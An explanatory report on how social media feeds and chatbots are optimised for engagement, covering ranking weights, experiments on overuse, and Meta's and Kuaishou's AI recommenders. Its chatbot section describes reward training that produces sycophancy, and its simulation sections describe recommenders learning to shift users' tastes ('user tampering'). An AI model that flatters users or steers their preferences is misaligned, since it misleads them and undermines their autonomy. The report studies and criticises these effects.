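# Using AI to increase user engagement: feeds, chatbots and the harms at issue

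## What engagement is and how feeds were built to raise it

Engagement is the measurable use of a product. For a social media feed, that means clicks, likes, comments, reshares and time spent watching. For a chatbot, it means messages sent and minutes of conversation. For both, it includes how often people come back. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system to raise these numbers. Since the early 2010s, social media companies have done this by using machine learning to decide which posts each person sees first. Newer AI gives them more ways to raise engagement, and lets companies that never ran a feed do so too.

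Platform engineers tend to use "engagement" more narrowly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, uses the word only for actions on a single item and treats retention, the decision to come back, separately. Companies usually state retention as a share, such as the percentage of people new to the app on 1 March who opened it again 30 days later. A change to a feed can raise clicks but lower retention.

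### Why companies track it

A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time in front of the ads. Their activity also yields data for targeting ads better, which makes keeping them there even more profitable. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as self-reinforcing. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and its parent company, Meta (2026), still lists engagement levels and reliance on advertising among the risks to its business. Revenue also depends on how people spend that time. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in early 2018 that time people spend interacting with each other is more profitable than time they spend passively watching, as reported in WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018).

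With a subscription, someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day pays the same monthly fee as someone who uses it for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. But the heavy user is presumably less likely to cancel, so a subscription business has its own reason to watch retention.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that revenue arrives too slowly to guide a feed's choice of each post. A company may care about income or happy users, he writes, but neither goal determines what an algorithm should show one person at one moment. Clicks are more useful for this because every post is either clicked or not. So engineers optimise a proxy, a quantity they can measure, in place of the thing that matters. Engagement is a fairly good proxy for the company's income. Companies also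 treat it as a proxy for what users get out of the product, but it is a weaker one because people can keep watching things they do not value.

### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens Facebook, the system first gathers every post it could show, typically more than a thousand. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely the person is to like, comment on or reshare each remaining post, among other actions. The system combines these estimates into a single score for each post, sorts the posts by score, and finally breaks up runs of similar items. All this happens in the second or so the page takes to load, according to *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), Facebook's own account of its ranking.

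The part that makes the estimates is a ranking model. It learns from records of behaviour, roughly by finding what people with similar histories did when they saw similar posts. Engineers then multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare)

Here P is the model's estimated probability and w is a number that people at the company choose. Lada and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a user named Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. With invented probabilities, a like worth 1 and a comment worth 30, the two posts come out like this:

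| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score if a reshare is worth 30 | Score if a reshare is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running video | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.660 | 0.603 |
| Milky Way article | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.545 |

At the higher reshare weight, the article scores 0.08 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.83 and ranks first. At the lower weight, its last term shrinks from 0.30 to 0.015, and the video ranks first instead. Juan's tastes and the two posts are the same in both columns. Both weights come from Facebook, which used 30 for substantial reshares in 2018 and cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020.

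Working formulas are longer, often by hundreds of terms, and companies rarely publish them. Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula in 2023, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75. Twitter had already changed the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

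Companies judge such changes mainly by A/B tests, in which they randomly give users one of two versions of a product and compare their behaviour. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than random noise comes from the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, and that effects can reverse after that. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month those users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Narayanan describes a similar case, in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. He also points out that an A/B test of any length cannot detect a feed's damage to public debate, because the control group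 lives in the same society.

### From newest first to predicted engagement

Early feeds showed the newest posts first. By 2010 Facebook used a hand-written formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, a fixed weight for the type of post (photos above text, for instance) and the post's age. It involved no machine learning. Over the following years, Facebook replaced it with models that predict engagement. Instagram and Twitter also moved to such models in 2016, and Reddit did in 2021. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016, went furthest, with a main feed that hardly depends on whom the user follows.

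YouTube's history shows how much a feed's effects depend on which user reaction the company measures. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. After it added watch time to the ranking objective, clicks fell at first, but retention rose over the long term.

There was a practical case for ranking. Instagram found that before it introduced an algorithm, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, so what they saw already depended on when they happened to log in. Ranking also raises engagement. In experiments during 2020, researchers moved some users to a nearly chronological feed, and they spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. A group that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these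 results, caution that the ranked feeds in such comparisons also use quality filters and other ranking factors, so the gap measures the effect of the whole ranking system, not just of predicted engagement.

### Facebook's 2018 change of weights

The best-documented change of weights followed a fall in comments, likes and reshares on Facebook through 2017, which its data scientists never fully explained. That December, staff put together a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. Publicly, Mosseri (2018) presented the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* as a way to favour posts that start conversations, and Zuckerberg said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen later revealed the worry about falling engagement. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported on them in *Facebook Tried to Make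 Its Platform a Healthier Place* for the Wall Street Journal, as did Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* for CNN.

Under the new scale, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a bare reshare 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. The Journal reports 30 points for replying to an event invitation, while CNN reports 15. A multiplier then reduced the total if the people involved were not close, down to 0.3 for strangers. To set these values, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and ran experiments on how feedback affects the number of original posts people write. Substantial reshares got the top weight even though many of those surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared.

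It worked for the business, at least for a while. Daily use mostly rose in Facebook's tests. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. Both could be true, because the platform includes more than the News Feed.

Facebook's data scientists later wrote that the approach had had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", including politics and news, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshares. An internal study in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook's researchers that they had become more negative in response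 to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of it.

This evidence varies in strength. BuzzFeed's chief executive also complained to Facebook, but BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the algorithm. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct, with nothing to compare it against. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the staff memos were about what the feed rewarded. The tests on one component are stronger evidence. The 2018 system boosted posts that it predicted people would comment on or reshare further down a chain of reshares. When Facebook reduced that boost for civic and health topics, less false content spread.

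Facebook made that reduction permanent for those topics in spring 2020. Its integrity team wanted to extend it, and Zuckerberg was open to a test, but the team leader's memo of the meeting says, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Besides the reshare cut, Facebook that year lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, after it had started at 5 points and already dropped to 1.5. Comments kept their high weight, and Narayanan suspects that this shifted the advantage to posts that bait people into commenting, though nobody outside the company has been able to check.

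### What newer AI adds

The systems described so far choose among posts other people have written, using little information about what the posts contain. The ranking models that Narayanan described in 2023 relied mainly on users' behaviour and were not very accurate. On most platforms, users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The most direct way to improve these models is through a better understanding of posts and users. A language model, trained on large amounts of text so that it can read, write and converse, can identify what a new post is about before anyone has reacted to it.

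X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published feed code that shows part of this shift. A model with the architecture of the company's language model Grok predicts 15 actions for each post, and X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Despite this architecture, the ranking model learns from the sequence of things a user has liked, replied to and shared, while a separate service sorts posts by category and catches spam. In 2023 Narayanan wrote that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore how long a person pauses over a post, and counted this in its favour, but the 2026 list includes it. Meta credits AI recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025.

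AI can also generate the items in a feed. Feeds already influenced what publishers made, as the Polish party's estimate suggests, but publishers had to notice what worked and could refuse to make it. A company that generates posts or videos can produce many versions, measure the reactions and make more of whatever held attention, without relying on an outside author. Meta (2025) told investors in its remarks on that same quarter that better recommendation would matter more as the volume of AI content grows.

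Conversation is the largest departure from the feed. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, in response to what that person has just told it, and developers can train it on how people respond. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. People cannot score millions of replies by hand, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the scores. They can use this model to train the chatbot, or to pick the draft reply with the highest predicted score before the user sees any, much as a feed picks the post with the highest predicted engagement.

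The result depends on where the scores come from. If a reply scores well when the user keeps talking, the developer is optimising engagement directly. Scoring replies by whether the user clicks a thumbs-up rewards approval instead, and one known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A developer could produce sycophancy without trying to increase hours of use.

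It is unclear how much any of these methods raises engagement beyond what ranked feeds had already achieved, or how much they harm users' wellbeing and autonomy. Autonomy here means a person's ability to direct their own time, beliefs and choices by reasons they would endorse.

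## A formal model of users who keep watching what they do not value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out when time spent fails as a proxy for the value people get from a feed. They assume a company whose only aim is to make its users happy, so their argument doesn't depend on advertising or greed. Such a company can still make people worse off, because it can observe what they do but not what they get out of it.

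The paper's example is a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties it almost without noticing. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

### The model

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having two parts. The impulsive part, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective part, "system 2", looks ahead and weighs the session against other things the person could be doing. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how sessions tend to go.

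Four quantities describe a feed and its user:

- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see one more.
- q, or span, is the chance after each item that the reflective part still has an interest in continuing.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective part while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time one item takes.

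While the interest lasts, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that they would like to stop, but can't until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. So:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. With invented numbers, v = 3 and W = 1, four feeds come out like this:

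| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Items after that | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.50 | 0.900 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.900 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| Longer interest | 0.50 | 0.944 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 35 |
| Too moreish | 0.96 | 0.900 | 10 | 24 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

In an A/B test against the starting feed, the more moreish feed would win with 73% more viewing, even though it gives the user 42% less value. The feed with longer-lasting interest gives the user about three times as much value as the more moreish one, but its sessions are the same length, so the company cannot tell the two feeds apart by session length.

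If the company keeps raising p, sessions grow to 30 items, where the net value is exactly zero. If p rises further, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises time leaves people no better off than if they had never opened the app. Retention would barely show this decline, since a user who nets 11 comes back as reliably as one who nets 19. In a real population some people have better alternatives and leave sooner, so long sessions from a shrinking number of users are a bad sign.

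The main theorem covers feeds that differ in every respect at once. If the feed that maximises time is worse for the user than another available feed, then compared with the best feed it is either more moreish, or it holds people's interest longer while giving them less value per item. A long series of instructional videos would do the latter if one short video could have answered the question. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising time comes close to maximising value. A somewhat more moreish feed may even be better for the user, because moreish items can also be more enjoyable.

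The harm depends on what content the company has to choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who can bioengineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible. The comparison is closer to literal now that companies can generate posts and videos. In the model, having more options can lengthen the longest session a company can achieve but never shorten it, and may raise or lower the value the user gets from that session.

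To find out which kind of feed it has, a company could survey people after sessions, or suggest a break and see who leaves. A break matters little to people who are still interested, but it gives those who were watching only because the feed kept going a chance to stop. Ordinary behavioural data are less useful because, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues, they over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

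The model generously assumes that users' reflective part forecasts its own lapses correctly. It also leaves out any attempt by users to train the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model to study how far ahead a user must look to steer the algorithm towards her own interests.

### How much of their use people would rather avoid

None of this establishes how moreish real feeds are. An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song comes closer. They reported it in *Digital Addiction* (2021), which the American Economic Review published in 2022. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, using ads that did not mention phone use, and had them install an app that logged screen time. They tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and counted all six as social media.

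A random 60% of participants got an extra feature that let them set a daily limit for any app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most people could not reopen it immediately. Setting a limit was optional and earned them nothing. Even so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

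Separately, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less during that period. Their daily use was still 19 minutes below the comparison group's in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes below in the three after that. This suggests that use is habit-forming, so using less now makes people want less later.

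The paper's best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from an economic model that combines the results for the limit and the bonus. In the model, the limit's early effect, about 24 minutes a day, measures how much use temptation adds directly. Extra use today also strengthens the habit, which increases use tomorrow. Because the bonus's effect wore off slowly, habit roughly doubles temptation's long-run effect, to 48 of 153 minutes a day.

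The experiment measured 16%, and 31% is an extrapolation. It fits poorly with one observation, that the limit's effect shrank slightly when it should have grown as people's habits faded. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes their estimate too low. They also guided people through setting limits, and they expect that simply offering the feature would have had less effect. Because they did not vary the feed, the result concerns how much people use these apps beyond what they would choose in advance, whatever the cause. Ranking by predicted engagement is only one possible cause.

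The effect varies widely between users. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same data, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People who overuse a product can still be better off with it. The brief puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the US, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The more moreish feed in the table likewise has a positive net value despite its nine unwanted items. The payments to cut back raised an index of wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

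### Changing what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's tastes are fixed. If a feed can change those tastes, it can also raise engagement by making people want whatever is easiest to supply.

Reinforcement learning on total engagement over a long period rewards anything that makes later sessions longer, including changes in the user, even if nobody intends them. Training a ranking model to predict the reaction to each post creates no particular incentive to change the user.

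Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste and each item are directions on a circle, and the closer the two directions, the more the user engages. Tastes drift towards what the user expects the feed to offer. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

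They then compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on the total over the whole interaction. To see what the changes in taste were worth, they scored the chosen items by users' tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed on a random feed:

| Recommender | By tastes at the time (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
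|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but from items that had no value to users by their original tastes. The short-run one shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less, so a short horizon is only a partial safeguard. In the last row, Carroll and colleagues added the other two scores to the training objective, which penalises the recommender for shifting tastes. They describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight. It is about 8% relative to the short-run recommender but 30% relative to the unpenalised long-run one, which few companies would consider slight.

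In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Their simulation has five users, from strong left to strong right, and 30 recommendations each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing these users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

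For a left-wing user, the algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and for the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user now liked more. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist could not be polarised in this way and got centrist articles. The strategy also worked on users who had not been part of the training.

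The algorithm settled on tampering every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, even though tampering barely increased engagement. A crude rule that recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the best source got about as much engagement. This suggests that a company could give up tampering and lose little engagement, but also that a company watching only engagement would have no reason to notice the tampering.

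Both simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use a way to change users' tastes. But the researchers built that possibility in, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a setup in which manipulation is rewarded. Real tastes may be harder to change, or may change in ways a recommender can't predict. The field evidence so far concerns a milder effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social good made a platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the feed shifted. A temporary influence can therefore have lasting effects through the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't show an algorithm learning to steer people by itself.

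### The autonomy argument

Wasted time is one complaint against these systems. Another is that they interfere with people's control over their own lives, and it can be set out in steps:

1. People have an interest in autonomy, in running their lives by their own reasons, and not only in feeling content.
2. Persuasion offers someone a reason and leaves them to weigh it. Other influences bypass reflection: they work whether or not the person would accept them after thinking it over.
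3. Training on engagement rewards both kinds of influence, and favours bypassing reflection wherever that keeps people longer.
4. So such training will sometimes produce systems that direct people's time, and perhaps their wants, by something other than their own reasons.
5. That is a loss to them even if they are content with the result.

The difference between persuasion and manipulation arises at the second step, and philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same authors, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The 2018 definition fits a shift in taste that nobody noticed better than it fits autoplay, because anyone can see the next video start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's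 *The Ethics of Manipulation* counts nagging and threatening to sulk as manipulation, though neither is hidden. A rival account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this account also fails. It is also hard to apply to a ranking model, which has no views about norms.

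The argument holds without the word, because what matters is whether people would still accept an influence if they knew how it worked. Someone who signs up for a wine course knows that it will change what they like, and wants it to. Hardly anyone would sign up for a feed if they were told it would show them a week of posts they hate to make them click more eagerly on their own side's posts afterwards.

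The last step is the most contested. Carroll's simulated users would presumably say at the end that the feed suited them well, but they would be judging by tastes that the recommender had given them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting different versions of one person score the same event differently. Satisfaction afterwards therefore can't show that the change was good. Someone who thinks that only felt wellbeing matters won't be persuaded, and will have no objection to a feed that gets people happily hooked. But suppose a man's family secretly throws away job offers from abroad so that he will stay nearby. Even if he is content, most people would think the family had wronged him, because the decision was his to make.

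### Does use reveal what people prefer?

Many economists would say that use reveals preference, because people who open these apps many times a day would stop if they didn't value them. On this view, anyone who wants to override that preference is being paternalistic.

The limit experiment is a problem for this reply because setting a limit is also a choice. The same people who scrolled for two and a half hours a day chose, without being paid, to have their phones stop them. They also didn't seem strongly attached to that time, since people gave up 39% of it for $2.50 an hour.

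That still leaves the question of which choice reflects what a person values. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective part's preferences are the real ones. A critic could object that people are prone to guilt and good intentions when they plan, and know better what they enjoy in the moment. Some evidence supports this objection, since about 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use. But if the limits had reflected only good intentions, people would have dropped them after living with them for a while, and only about 4% opted out for good. Researchers have since measured wanting and liking separately in a trial of chatbots, and others have ranked feeds by what people say they want to see.

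Use is also weak evidence of value in two other situations. People may stay on a platform because everyone they know is there, even if they would prefer that it didn't exist. And if the feed has shaped a preference, citing that preference to defend the feed is circular.

The charge of paternalism has force against a ban for adults, but very little against a limit that people set for themselves or a default limit that they can switch off. Allcott and colleagues suggest a further compromise, in which people can extend a limit only after waiting a few minutes, when the temptation may have passed. They would also let users determine which features count as addictive rather than merely engaging, by calling a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would rather not have it.

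Penalising shifts in taste is harder to defend on these grounds. Somebody at the company has to decide which shifts are safe, and the measures Carroll and colleagues use would also penalise a feed that helped someone discover jazz. They accept this for the sake of caution. But leaving the feed alone isn't neutral either, since somebody at Facebook decided a comment was worth 30 likes.

The argument is hardest to apply to children. The experiment included only adults, and Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. A tool that holds adolescents to their own plans may therefore be of little use to them, so parents, companies or legislators decide for them.

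## Meta's use of language models to rank its feeds

Each day, about 3.6 billion people open at least one of Meta's apps, which include Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp. Meta has been building language models into the systems that choose what these people see, and every quarter it tells investors how much more they are using its products. These figures are some of the little public evidence on whether newer AI raises engagement more than older ranking systems did. However, Meta has an interest in supporting its share price, and the figures combine the effects of language models with those of many other factors.

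### What a language model does in a feed

Meta's simplest use of language models is to label posts. By mid-2026 a language model was processing every public post in Instagram's main feed and Reels, the app's short videos. It analysed each one "across dimensions from topics to tone", according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta's ranking, recommendation and content-policy systems can then use the labels.

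Labels help most with new posts. Suppose a woman with forty followers uploads her first video, about repairing a wooden canoe. A ranking model that learns mainly from behaviour has almost no data on the video until some people have watched it. A language model can identify the subject from the caption and speech, so the system can immediately offer the video to people who like boat restoration. In the second quarter of 2026, over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Meta also credits faster infrastructure for getting new videos to people sooner.

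A second use of language models is to infer what someone is interested in. An ordinary ranking model may learn that people who watch videos A and B tend to watch C. A language model can use its general knowledge to guess why. For example, someone watching crib reviews and videos on parental leave is probably expecting a baby, and might want advice on sleep even if they have never searched for it. Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) describes plans for recommenders that use a language model's general knowledge and reasoning in this way. Such a system could also infer that someone is lonely or can't sleep. A system trained on engagement will use that information if it helps predict what will keep the person watching.

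Language models also help to build the ranking system. Meta says they generate better training data, though it doesn't explain how. A model could plausibly judge whether a video matches a person's interests, far more often than paid reviewers could. Agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks, also evaluate the quality of content, detect trends and test changes to ranking. By October 2026 Meta was testing whether its new model, Muse Wonder, could improve the recommendation and advertising systems on its own, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of that month's earnings call by the financial site 东方财富网.

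With these changes, the feed can keep the same objective and go on ranking posts by a weighted score. Better labels make the predictions more accurate, but people at the company still choose what the predictions are for.

### Predicting the next video like the next word

A more radical approach changes the recommender itself. Developers train a generative recommender to predict the next item a person will engage with from the items and actions before it, much as they train a language model to predict the next word of a text from the words before it.

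*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) describes an early large recommender built by Meta's researchers. Its architecture, HSTU, reads a user's history as one long sequence of posts and reactions. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and raised an engagement measure by 12.4% in A/B tests. Like language models, it improved predictably as Meta used more computing power to train it, which gave the company a reason to build bigger recommenders. But HSTU was not a language model, because it learned from users' behaviour rather than text.

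Predicting an item is harder than predicting a word in one respect. A language model chooses among perhaps a hundred thousand pieces of words, while a large platform has billions of posts and gets new ones every second. The usual solution is to give each post a "semantic ID", a short sequence of codes running from coarse to fine, so that similar posts start with the same codes. Say a sourdough video has the code 12-7-301, where most posts under 12 concern food and most under 12-7 concern bread. (The numbers here are invented, and real codes have no such tidy names.) After reading a user's history, the model might give code 12 a probability of 0.20, then code 7 a probability of 0.30 given 12, then code 301 a probability of 0.05 given both. The probability of the whole sequence is:

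0.20 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.003

The system keeps the most probable sequences and looks up the posts they belong to, so it doesn't have to score every post on the platform. Because the codes can come from a post's content, a new post can get a code before anyone has seen it.

Meta has tried this with an actual language model on Forum, its separate app for heavy users of Facebook Groups. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (Tandon, 2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to produce semantic IDs directly from information about the user. Forum was too new to have enough data, so Meta trained the model on activity across Facebook Groups. The semantic IDs came from Facebook's main feed and still worked in the new app. If that holds more widely, a company with one large feed can give a new product a competent recommender from its first day, which a start-up could not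 easily match.

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has gone further and published test results. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing the successive models of a conventional feed with a single generative model. One part of the model processes the user's history, and another generates three codes for each video it recommends.

Training such a model only on past behaviour would mostly teach it to imitate the old recommender, because people could only watch what the old recommender had shown them. Kuaishou therefore adds reinforcement learning. A reward model predicts how the user would react to each candidate video, and uses a neural network to combine the predictions into a single score. The main model then learns to recommend videos that score highly. Older feeds used a similar weighted score, but in the last step of ranking rather than to train the recommender.

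In A/B tests, OneRec raised time spent by 0.54% in Kuaishou's main app and by 1.24% in a lighter version. It also cost about a tenth as much to run as the old pipeline, which leaves money for a larger model. A later version, OneRec-Think, reasons in text before it makes recommendations, and Kuaishou reported that this raised time spent by 0.159%.

Facebook's results are about the same size. By the third quarter of 2026 it had introduced generative retrieval worldwide, in which a generative model proposes the candidates and other models still rank them. According to 东方财富网, the system supplied about half of what people saw in Facebook Reels and a quarter of the main-feed posts that didn't come from friends. It raised Reels watch time by 1%. Meta is still developing recommenders built around a language model. In July 2026 it said that a large model trained on recommendation data had improved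 steadily with scale, which it called a first research milestone.

A 1% gain from changing one part of a mature system is worth a lot to a company of Meta's size, but it is much smaller than the growth figures Meta puts at the top of its reports.

### What Meta has reported

Meta's figures use several baselines. Some compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Others give the increase that Meta says a particular set of changes "drove", presumably compared with users who did not get the changes. The table draws on the two calls already cited, on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) and, for the third quarter, on the Chinese translation.

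| Quarter | Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Instagram Reels watch time, US | over 30% | a year earlier |
| Q4 2025 | Views of Facebook feed and video posts, excluding ads | 7% | no changes that quarter |
| Q4 2025 | Time spent on Threads | 20% | no changes that quarter |
| Q1 2026 | Time spent on Instagram Reels | 10% | no ranking changes that quarter |
| Q1 2026 | Facebook video time, worldwide | over 8% | the previous quarter |
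| Q2 2026 | Time spent on Instagram, worldwide | 10% or more | a year earlier |
| Q2 2026 | Facebook video time, worldwide | 9% | a year earlier |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram sessions | 0.15% | no new Reels release |
| Q3 2026 | Time per user on Instagram | 10% or more | a year earlier |
| Q3 2026 | Instagram Reels watch time | over 4% | no new Reels release |

The row for sessions needs some unpacking. A session is one visit to the app. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta shipped what it called its largest single improvement to Reels ranking so far, and said it raised sessions on Instagram by 15 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the increase was 0.15%. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would open it one extra time every 67 days or so. It would take about 64 such gains, each on top of the last, to raise sessions by 10%:

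1.0015⁶⁴ ≈ 1.10

The same 0.15% gain looks larger for Meta because Instagram has 2 billion daily users. Even if each of them opened it only once a day, the gain would add 3 million visits a day. Meta also reported particular strength in time spent and reshares from this release but gave no numbers.

That release is poor evidence about language models, because Meta attributes its results to faster computation and a new architecture that draws on more of each user's history. The following quarter's 4% gain in watch time came from other changes. The system began scoring a series of videos together instead of scoring each one separately, and Meta adjusted how it uses watch time as a signal. These changes all involve machine learning, but none of them requires a language model.

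### Why the yearly growth is not all due to AI

The yearly figures are even harder to interpret, because they also reflect everything else that happened during the year. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said better recommendations were the main reason for Instagram's year-over-year growth in the second quarter of 2026, and she may well be right.

One such thing is that Meta has more users. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* that daily users across Meta's apps rose by 40 million in the third quarter of 2026, to 3.64 billion. That increase of about 1.1% adds to total time even if existing users don't watch any more than before. Hutchinson points to better internet connections in India, now Meta's largest market by users. However, user growth can't explain the last yearly figure in the table, because that figure is per person.

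Outside events also affect use. WhatsApp set its record for messages during the 2026 World Cup final, while internet outages in Iran and restrictions in Russia slightly reduced Meta's total users early in the year. Some of the growth may also come from people having more to watch. Meta uses AI to dub videos into other languages, and by early 2026 over half a billion people on each of Facebook and Instagram were watching translated videos every week. Meta says that this dubbing, which is separate from its use of AI to rank feeds, has increased time spent on Instagram.

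The increases that Meta attributes to specific changes are better evidence, since they seem to come from experiments. But Meta chooses which ones to announce, and doesn't give margins of error or say how long the tests ran. Short tests can mislead, as when more clickbait made Facebook's users more active at first but less active in the long run. A 10% increase in time spent on Reels doesn't mean a 10% increase in time spent on Instagram, because people may have watched Reels instead of looking at friends' photos.

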